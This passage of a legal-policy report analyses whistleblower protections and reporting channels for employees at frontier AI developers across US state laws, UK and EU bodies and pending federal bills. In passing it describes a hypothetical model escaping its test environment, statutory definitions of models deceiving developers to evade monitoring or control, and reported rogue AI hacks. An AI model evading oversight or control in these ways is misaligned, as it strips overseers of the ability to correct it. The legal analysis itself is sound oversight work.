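| Sarbanes-Oxley | A "federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", among others | An agency that only tests or advises does not fit | Whether the Commerce Department's other powers count |
| Dodd-Frank | The SEC | CAISI does not qualify | Nothing |
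| Section 4712, for federal contractors | Named officials, including those who manage the contract | Most CAISI staff do not qualify | Whether a testing agreement could count as a contract or grant |

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee could argue that the relevant agency is the whole Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security and its export-control investigators. The company would answer that the words "regulatory or law enforcement" would exclude almost no office if a testing laboratory could qualify through another office in the same department. The company has the better argument, but an employee with evidence of fraud can avoid the dispute by sending the same report to the SEC.

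The phrase "a federal authority", from section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, matters more to AI staff. The state added the section in its 2025 law on frontier AI. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing certain risks, and it protects some reports of catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law. If CAISI is a federal authority, a covered employee could therefore bring it a safety concern that involves no lawbreaking.

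A company could argue that an "authority" must have legal powers, and that CAISI has none over developers. The employee could point to another provision of the same law, reproduced in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. That provision requires a developer in an emergency to tell "an authority, including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". The legislature evidently knew how to require jurisdiction, and it did not do so in section 1107.1. The company would reply that both examples in the provision are bodies with real powers, which suggests that "authority" normally means such a body. A court that wanted to encourage safety reports would probably side with the employee. The employee can avoid the risk by also writing to the California Attorney General, whom section 1107.1 names.

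The federal trade-secret immunity is easier to apply, because a CAISI scientist is probably a "government official" whether or not CAISI regulates anything. The engineer would still need to suspect a violation of law before handing over the logs.

### The UK list of prescribed persons

In Britain, the Secretary of State designates "prescribed persons" to receive reports, by order under the whistleblowing legislation. The government's *Whistleblowing* list of them, in the version of 26 November 2025, does not include the AI Security Institute.

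The institute is an unusual candidate for the list. According to the UK government's guidance, most of the more than 60 bodies and people on it are there because they have authority over their sector or oversee it, often as its regulator. However, the list also includes the NSPCC, a children's charity that can go to court to protect a child but does not regulate anyone.

A worker in London who told the institute about a dangerous model would therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who told a newspaper. If the worker had already told the employer, a confidential conversation with government testers should be much easier to defend as reasonable than a newspaper interview. But a tribunal would still have to decide whether the disclosure was reasonable, and the employer would hear of the problem before the testers did.

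Several bodies on the list could take part of an AI report:

- The Information Commissioner covers data protection, so a worker could report that a developer had trained a model on personal data unlawfully.
- Ofcom covers online services regulated under the Online Safety Act, which may include some chatbots.
- The Competition and Markets Authority covers sales and services that harm consumers, as well as competition between companies.
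- The Financial Conduct Authority covers the conduct of financial firms, including firms that use AI.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices, some of which contain AI.
- The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and local authorities cover dangers to workers and to the public.

The last entry extends to dangers that people's work creates for the public. An engineer in London could argue that running a model that can reach a hospital's computers creates such a danger. Local councils usually enforce health and safety law in offices, so the correct recipient for a frontier developer's London office might be the borough council.

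Legally, the council would be a stronger recipient than the AI Security Institute, because its inspectors can order a business to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury. The engineer would be protected if they met the usual requirements and reasonably believed that the matter fell within the council's remit and that the information was substantially true. In practice, a council inspector seems unlikely to read a frontier developer's network log and issue a notice against a model. The inspector could ask the AI Security Institute for help, but the engineer would have no control over whether that happened.

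Ministers could fix the protection problem by adding the institute to the list, which would take an order but no new act. They would have to describe the subjects the institute covers, perhaps as serious risks from advanced AI, and the institute would need staff to receive reports. Members of the House of Lords have proposed larger changes. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, reintroduced in March 2025, would create an AI Authority, and Baroness Kramer has proposed an Office of the Whistleblower for all industries. Adding the institute would be quicker than either, but the institute would still need a company's consent to examine a model.

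### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These providers have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

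The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, obtain access to it and require the provider to take corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also require a provider to take a model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The duties also come close to the engineer's concern, because providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*).

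Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. If an employee's report leads to an inspection, inspectors could question that employee about the matter they reported, alongside colleagues who do not know about the report.

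The office may be too small to use all of this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The new regulation requires the office to have adequate resources, but subject to the normal EU budget. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, urged the office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The EU might have learned of it earlier from an insider.

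### How the whistleblower tool works

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them, and AIWI adds suppliers. A report goes through these steps:

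1. The insider fills in an online form in any official EU language, attaches any documents and decides whether to give a name.
2. The tool provides a secure inbox. The office can ask questions through it, and the insider can answer without revealing who they are.
3. The office confirms within seven working days that it has received the report.
4. Within 14 working days it tells the insider whether it is competent to handle the matter. If it isn't, it can refer the case to a national channel.
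5. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all reports and need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI thinks these promises are stronger than those of other EU-level channels but says it cannot check whether the office keeps them. AIWI gave limited advice on the tool's policies, so its praise is not entirely independent.

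If the office asks about a test that only five people saw, the company will know roughly where to look for the source, as it would after a leak to the press. The insider may want to leave out details that only one person could know, and to ask through the inbox how the office plans to approach the company.

The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool covers possible breaches of the AI Act's rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The Commission also welcomes reports of other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An employee can therefore tell the office about an activity that breaks no rule, but may not be protected for doing so.

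People without a professional connection can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it is of little use for frontier safety because it excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the act, which contain the main duties on general-purpose models. It also requires complainants to identify themselves. Companies that build products on another provider's model have their own channel for those articles. An outside safety researcher who hears of a problem from a friend at a developer generally has neither a professional connection nor access to that channel, so the friend would have to make the report.

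### Article 87 and its limits

The protection comes from Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. It applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them, and it took effect on 2 August 2026. For the reporting tool's first eight months, insiders therefore had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also fell under another area the directive covered, such as product safety or data protection.

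The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 87, but it changed what people can report under it by postponing the main duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An employee who reports before December 2027 that a company is not meeting those duties for its hiring software may be told that the duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the change matters much less to staff at frontier developers.

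The directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so its text supports protection for someone who uses the tool. Employees enforce that protection through national law and courts. In a 2025 guide to the directive, written before the tool opened, Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which could refer cases to Brussels. They also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. A cautious employee would ask a local lawyer whether their country has done so, and could also report to the national authority.

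Where the law works as intended, it gives employees strong protection. An employer who dismisses an employee after a report has to show that the report was not the reason. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk, the act's term for the most capable models, lacks adequate cybersecurity protection. Employees can also disclose trade secrets when necessary to reveal the breach.

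The hardest question for the engineer in the developer's Paris office is whether the act covers the model. Koivula and Koch find it unclear whether a danger that comes only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the engineer's model has no customers. Under one of the act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, the duties should not apply to a provider's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

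The engineer could use that recital to argue the opposite. If staff use the new model to write the code behind the company's commercial chatbot, the internal use may be essential to a product. If the model can reach other people's computers, it may also affect their rights. Neither argument is certain to succeed, but the engineer needs only reasonable grounds to think there was a breach, and the AI Office could say within 14 working days whether it considers itself competent. The report would be much easier to defend if the model were a new version of one already on sale in Europe.

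### Staff outside the EU

An engineer in California can use the tool, but Article 87 will not normally protect them. AIWI explains that protection from retaliation depends on a contract governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch also consider people working in the EU covered, even if their contract comes from elsewhere. They agree with AIWI that someone outside the EU needs an EU employment contract, and citizenship makes no difference.

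American law offers little protection to employees who report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. California's section 1102.5 applies only when the employee suspects a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, which excludes the AI Act. If the conduct also broke a California law, the employee would still have to persuade a court that a foreign body is a "government agency". The AI Office is also not a "federal authority" in any ordinary American sense. AIWI suggests that the SEC's programme might protect an employee whose information also shows that a company misled its shareholders, but the employee would have to go through a separate SEC procedure.

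The American trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to EU officials in Brussels. A Californian who uploads logs through the AI Office's tool could therefore face a trade-secret claim that they would have avoided by sending the same logs in confidence to the state Attorney General to report a suspected crime. Describing the model's behaviour without attaching the logs would be safer, and the AI Office could use its own powers to demand them.

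Some companies have made a promise that goes further than Article 87. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta did not sign. As Kodama and Chen quote it, signatories commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities work-related information about systemic risks from the signatories' models, if that person reasonably believes the information. The quoted wording has no condition about where the person works and does not require a breach of law, so it seems to fit the California engineer's report almost exactly. The AI Office could treat a dismissal as evidence that the company was not following the code. That might deter the company from retaliating, but it would not give the engineer a clear right to sue over the dismissal.

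### The three bodies compared

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None; it can ask for access | None; it can ask for access | It can demand access, restrict a model in the EU and impose fines |
| Technical expertise | Tests frontier models, with an emphasis on national security | Tests frontier models and researches their safety | Evaluates models, with 36 staff in the unit when enforcement began |
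| Protection for the person reporting | Clear in New York; depends on the subject and the statute elsewhere | The same conditions as a report to the press | Covers breaches of the AI Act, mainly for staff in the EU or on EU contracts |
| Channel for individuals | None advertised | None advertised | Anonymous tool with deadlines for replies |

The AI Office is the best recipient for an employee in Europe who can identify a breach of the AI Act. Its small staff is a weakness, but hiring can fix that, and the act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Both safety institutes lack legal power, which hiring more scientists would not fix.

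An employee in California faces a different choice. The AI Office has the most power over the developer, but American law gives almost no protection to employees who report to it. Its strongest sanction is to keep a model off the European market, which would be costly for a company that planned to sell the model there but would matter much less to one that kept its best model for its own researchers in San Francisco.

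## California, New York and Illinois name recipients, 2025 to 2026

A California law in force since January 2026 names recipients for warnings about frontier AI. An engineer there who gets little protection from writing to EU authorities in Brussels can write to the state's Attorney General. New York completed its own law in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress overrides them first.

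All three laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they put heavier duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, using public information, could identify only xAI and OpenAI as frontier developers and only OpenAI as a large one. The laws probably cover more companies now because of newer models.

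### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for giving certain information to any of these recipients, or use a contract or policy to prevent it:

- the Attorney General
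- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must mean California's, because the act elsewhere tells the Attorney General to report to the state legislature. The ambiguity should rarely matter, since the act also covers reports to federal authorities, which include the US Attorney General. Luskin's doubt about members of Congress is more serious, and the Institute for Law & AI shares it.

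The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the developer has violated the act's safety rules, or its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

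- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count, however large. A risk from lawful federal government activity does not count either.

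A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of model weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death, injury or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
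- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to the Institute for Law & AI, this definition could be read broadly to cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because theft of weights is on the list. It could also be read narrowly to cover only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who builds or monitors test environments has a good claim to be covered, but one who writes product code and noticed the model's behaviour by chance has a weak one. A rule that depends on job responsibilities invites the kind of dispute faced by Charles Atchison, the weld inspector at Comanche Peak, who first got into trouble over defects outside his assigned area.

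Section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves, still protects employees outside this group when they report legal violations to any government agency. SB 53 also created new requirements whose violation these employees can report. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

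A large developer that ignores its framework now violates state law, so the engineer should read the framework first. If it requires the developer to isolate new models until they pass certain tests, and this one has not passed, the engineer can report a violation without being a covered employee or predicting a disaster.

SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. A covered employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Luskin objects that the section does not spell out back pay or damages, although the Institute for Law & AI reads it as extending the remedies already in the Labor Code.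 The institute criticizes the state's maximum fine for retaliation, which remains $10,000.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report the same dangers and violations anonymously. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

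The engineer's warning would therefore reach the board even if every manager disagreed with it. But this might take three months, and the company could keep using the model in the meantime.

Under SB 53, an employee who acts in good faith can use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punishes them. The act does not prohibit a company from looking for the source, who is easier to find if only a small safety team had access to the reported information. The act also does not define what makes a channel "reasonable", so a company might put its own lawyers in charge of it.

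### The Attorney General's hotline and yearly summary

Covered employees can call a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs for workers in every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the office is supposed to refer calls to the appropriate government authority. There may be no such authority if the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law.

The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's public records law. But unlike the EU's reporting tool, the act sets no deadline for answering the employee and does not require the office to hide the employee's name from the developer.

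From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The summary could be the first official indication of how much employees use the law. It need not cover reports that the office never reviewed, reports from other employees under section 1102.5, or what the state did in response.

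### Reporting an incident to the Office of Emergency Services

Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, the California agency that coordinates disaster response. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

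Any member of the public can also use the office's reporting mechanism. A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

An employee of a developer can file one of these reports as a member of the public. Whether the law protects the employee depends on what the report reveals.

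If a report to the office reveals a violation, such as an incident that the company has hidden for a month, section 1102.5 should protect any employee who makes it, because the office is a government agency. The Institute for Law & AI reaches the same conclusion.

SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include the Office of Emergency Services. A covered employee who sends the office a warning that reveals a danger but no violation could therefore lose the protection the law would have given the same warning at the Attorney General's office. The employee could point out that another provision lets the Office of Emergency Services pass on covered employees' reports, which suggests that the legislature expected it to have some, and that the act tells courts to interpret it liberally. The company would reply that the office may get those reports from the Attorney General, and that the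 legislature mentioned the office throughout the act but still left it off the list. The company probably has the better argument.

Another problem is that an employee may report an incident too early to be protected. Suppose a model deceives its overseers on Monday, the company finds out the same day and an employee files a report on Wednesday. The company still has most of its 15 days, so it has not yet broken the reporting rule. Unless the incident also shows a breach of the company's framework or some other law, the employee may have no protection for reporting a genuine incident to the office that collects such reports. A covered employee who fears a catastrophe can avoid the problem by sending the same information to the Attorney General.

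Many serious events do not count as critical safety incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. Under the law's definition, a model that breaks into another company's computers triggers the reporting duty only if it hurts someone, causes damage on a catastrophic scale or deceives its developer in the way the law describes.

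The act also contains two versions of the definition. For the company's reporting duty, theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code version, which determines who is a covered employee, also counts theft that results in property damage. An employee can therefore be covered for guarding against a kind of theft that their employer would not have to report.

The office may already have information about the engineer's model, because large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The companies write these summaries themselves, and Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, including rogue instances of models. If a summary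 describes the model as contained and the engineer's logs show otherwise, the engineer may be able to report a misleading statement, which is a violation.

### The dispute over SB 53's reach

The Institute for Law & AI considers it a major success of SB 53 that employees can report a wider range of problems. Employees are now protected when they tell the authorities that a developer has misdescribed its safety framework or failed to report an incident. Covered employees can also report a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken.

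*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, is much more critical of the law. Early drafts protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents, although contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the change concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause.

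Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists other amendments, including one that raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. That change also reduced the number of companies that must run an anonymous channel.

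The critics are right that a contractor, such as an outside tester who saw the engineer's model leave its environment, would have no protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5 unless a court treated the contractor as an employee. They are also right that the casualty threshold is unusually high. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it.

Under the law, an employee can report a violation before anyone is hurt, and a covered employee can report a danger that has not yet caused harm. The San Francisco Public Press is mistaken when it reports that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects employees only after harm has occurred. It treats the four critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report, but in the statute they determine who is a covered employee and what the company must report. Wiener told the newspaper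 that he thought protection applied before or after harm, and the statute's text supports that reading.

Rosenberg's crystal ball metaphor also overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof. Still, few engineers could confidently say whether a model that can reach other systems threatens 5 people or 500. That uncertainty may stop them from reporting even when a court would have protected them.

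SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not to the press, which weakens Gandhi's argument about trade secrets. Protecting contractors who report to the same recipients would give the Attorney General more confidential documents but would not make them public. Because the limits on recipients already guard against much of the harm that companies feared, it is harder to justify also limiting which workers are protected.

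For dangers that break no law, then, SB 53 probably does leave most workers out. For violations it leaves out contractors but no employees.

### Whether California can act on a report

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53's safety rules. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. The penalty provision does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though they too must report incidents. The act does not let the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services order a company to stop using a model. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken.

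California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can still investigate under other laws. In August 2026, he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which SB 53's reporting duty did not cover. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. An OpenAI employee with relevant evidence can now send it to the Attorney General, and section 1102.5 would protect the employee if they had reasonable cause to believe that the evidence disclosed a violation.

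The offices' technical expertise is harder to judge. In early 2026 the Institute for Law & AI urged the state to give both offices access to specialists who could evaluate incidents and catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a system that trusts companies to design their own risk management while government checks their claims. It treats how to sort and prioritise incident information as one of the main choices in carrying out the law, and concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

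One member of their writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state has recruited at least one person who has studied the law closely. It is unclear whether the state has enough staff to check a developer's logs.

California may strengthen the law. On 18 September 2026, after the rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). According to Moses, the order sought recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework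 is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Broader incident reporting would help employees as well as the state. If developers had to report any escape from a test environment, an employee who knew of an unreported one could report that failure as a violation to any government agency. A new statute would take time, though. Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a bill generally needs a two-thirds vote to take effect immediately.

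### New York: an office for incidents and an older law for employees

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident closely follow California's. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section. It does not name a recipient for employees' reports, prohibit retaliation or require an internal reporting channel.

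New York's law creates an office to receive incident reports inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Members of the public can also report incidents, but, as in California, the office is not required to review their reports.

Employees who use this route must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which the RAISE Act leaves intact. Section 740 may protect them better than SB 53 would, because the new office is plainly a public body and employees can report a danger without estimating how many people it could harm. From January 2027, they can also report violations of the RAISE Act itself, such as a breach of the company's safety framework.

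The main drawback is that section 740 usually requires employees to tell a supervisor first and wait a reasonable time. If the company has not reported an incident, an employee could argue that 72 hours is long enough to wait, because that is the company's deadline for reporting it, but a court could disagree.

The office can write rules and consider requiring more information from developers. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes it as a dedicated office funded by fees on the developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation by a large developer and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Unlike a nuclear licence, the statement only has to identify the company, its owners, its addresses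 and its contacts. The act does not let the office refuse permission because a model is dangerous.

### Illinois: a longer list and a provision with no list

Illinois followed California more closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's emergency management agency will administer the law, known as SB 315, in consultation with the attorney general. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects covered employees, defined as in California, and requires large developers to run the same kind of anonymous channel. Unlike California's law, it also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the emergency management agency, which collects incident reports.

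The state's general Whistleblower Act already gives employees broader protection. It covers any employee who tells a government or law enforcement agency about a practice that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. This provision has no casualty threshold and does not require the employee to tell a supervisor first. An engineer whose job falls outside the definition of a covered employee could use it.

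SB 315 adds a subsection to the Whistleblower Act that protects an employee for "disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of the AI law. Unlike the provisions on reports to government agencies and supervisors, the subsection names no recipient. An employee could cite *Digital Realty* and *MacLean* to argue that, because of this difference, it covers a report to a newspaper. Private-sector workers rarely have such protection.

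The company could reply that the new subsection covers only actual violations because, unlike the neighbouring provisions, it doesn't mention a good-faith belief that a violation occurred. An employee who was wrong about the law might then have no protection.

The act creates no private right to sue and does not let the attorney general seek penalties for retaliation, so a dismissed employee would need to bring a claim under the Whistleblower Act instead. The act also tries to exempt covered employees' reports from public records requests, but it refers to reports made under section 30, and the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court might well correct the error, and other exemptions might apply. Until this is settled, an employee would be safer leaving out of a report anything that would be dangerous to publish.

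Illinois does not require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028, when annual independent audits also begin. During 2027, an employee there can report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or an unreported incident as a violation of the act, but not a failure to follow a safety framework.

### The engineer in three states

Suppose the engineer's company is a large frontier developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, and in January 2027 an employee in each office has the same evidence. The table shows what each employee could do if the company had broken no law.

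| State | Recipient | Protection | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain covered colleagues | Only for a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach the catastrophic threshold | The Attorney General can investigate possible violations and seek up to $1 million for each; no power under SB 53 to stop the model |
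| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, or any other public body | Under section 740, if the danger is substantial and specific, usually after telling a supervisor | The office can make rules; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; no power under the RAISE Act to stop the model |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency, the attorney general or any other government agency | Under the Whistleblower Act, for a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; no power under SB 315 to stop the model |

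The Chicago employee has the clearest protection and the San Francisco employee the least certain, although most frontier companies are headquartered in California. But if the San Francisco employee has evidence that the company broke its own framework or misled the state about the model, Section 1102.5 would cover a report to either state office, whatever the employee's job, and the Attorney General would have a violation to pursue.

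The penalties in these three laws would not stop the model. If the company decided that the model was worth more to its research than a few million dollars, it could pay and carry on, and the employee who reported it would keep their job.

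## Federal bills on recipients and protection, 2025 to 2026

The new state laws don't let any official order a developer to stop using a model. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary that power, even over a model used only by a company's own staff. But it would not stop the company from firing an engineer who reported the model to the Secretary. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from May 2025, would protect the engineer but would not give anyone new power over the model.

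Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, nor had two related proposals from June. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Protects employees who report? | Creates or strengthens a recipient? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460), May 2025 | Yes, for violations, some dangers and security lapses | No | Introduced; not law |
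| Amendment 6115 to the defence bill, June 2026 | Yes, in nearly identical terms | No | Submitted in the Senate; not law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Yes, mainly for violations of federal law | Yes, CAISI | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | No | Yes, a new Under Secretary of Commerce | Introduced; not law |

### Recipients in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

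Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the act with four colleagues, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats. The Office of Senator Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) explains that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from going to the federal government, including Congress. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792* lists H.R. 3460 as the matching House bill.

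The act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would cover the outside tester whom California's SB 53 leaves out. They could report to any of these recipients:

- "the appropriate regulatory official" or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor
- someone else at the company whom they reasonably believe has authority to investigate misconduct, stop it or do something else about it

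It would also protect people who testify in or assist an investigation by Congress, the Justice Department or an appropriate agency.

The first entry works well in an industry with a regulator. An aircraft mechanic would know that the appropriate official works at the FAA, but the act does not say who that official is for a frontier model. An employee can avoid the question by writing to the US Attorney General, who can investigate crimes but has no general authority over the safety of models.

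The second entry may include state agencies, because the bill omits the word "Federal" from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's phrase "Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". A state attorney general's office enforces the law, so an employee who wrote to it would have a reasonable claim to protection. The company would answer that every other outside recipient on the list is federal, and that the only legal violations the bill covers are violations of federal law. California's Office of Emergency Services would be harder to count as a regulatory or law enforcement agency, because it mainly handles disasters. State legislators are not on the list.

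CAISI does not clearly fit the list either, because it neither regulates companies nor enforces the law. Although the list was written for AI workers, it would leave the same doubt as Sarbanes-Oxley about whether the main federal AI testing office counts as a recipient. A cautious employee would also send the report to a member of Congress.

The act's clearest improvement for private employees is that it includes Congress as a recipient. An engineer could warn a single senator about a dangerous but lawful model, whether or not Congress had opened an investigation. The act also covers slightly more internal recipients than Sarbanes-Oxley, because it still protects an employee who reasonably misjudges a colleague's authority.

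The list does not include the press. An employee who took the same facts to a newspaper, or to a safety researcher outside the government, would be in much the same position as Boeing's auditors.

### What employees could report under the act

Employees could report AI-related violations of federal law. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire the most advanced AI technology, such as model weights on a badly protected server, even if the lapse broke no law and no theft occurred.

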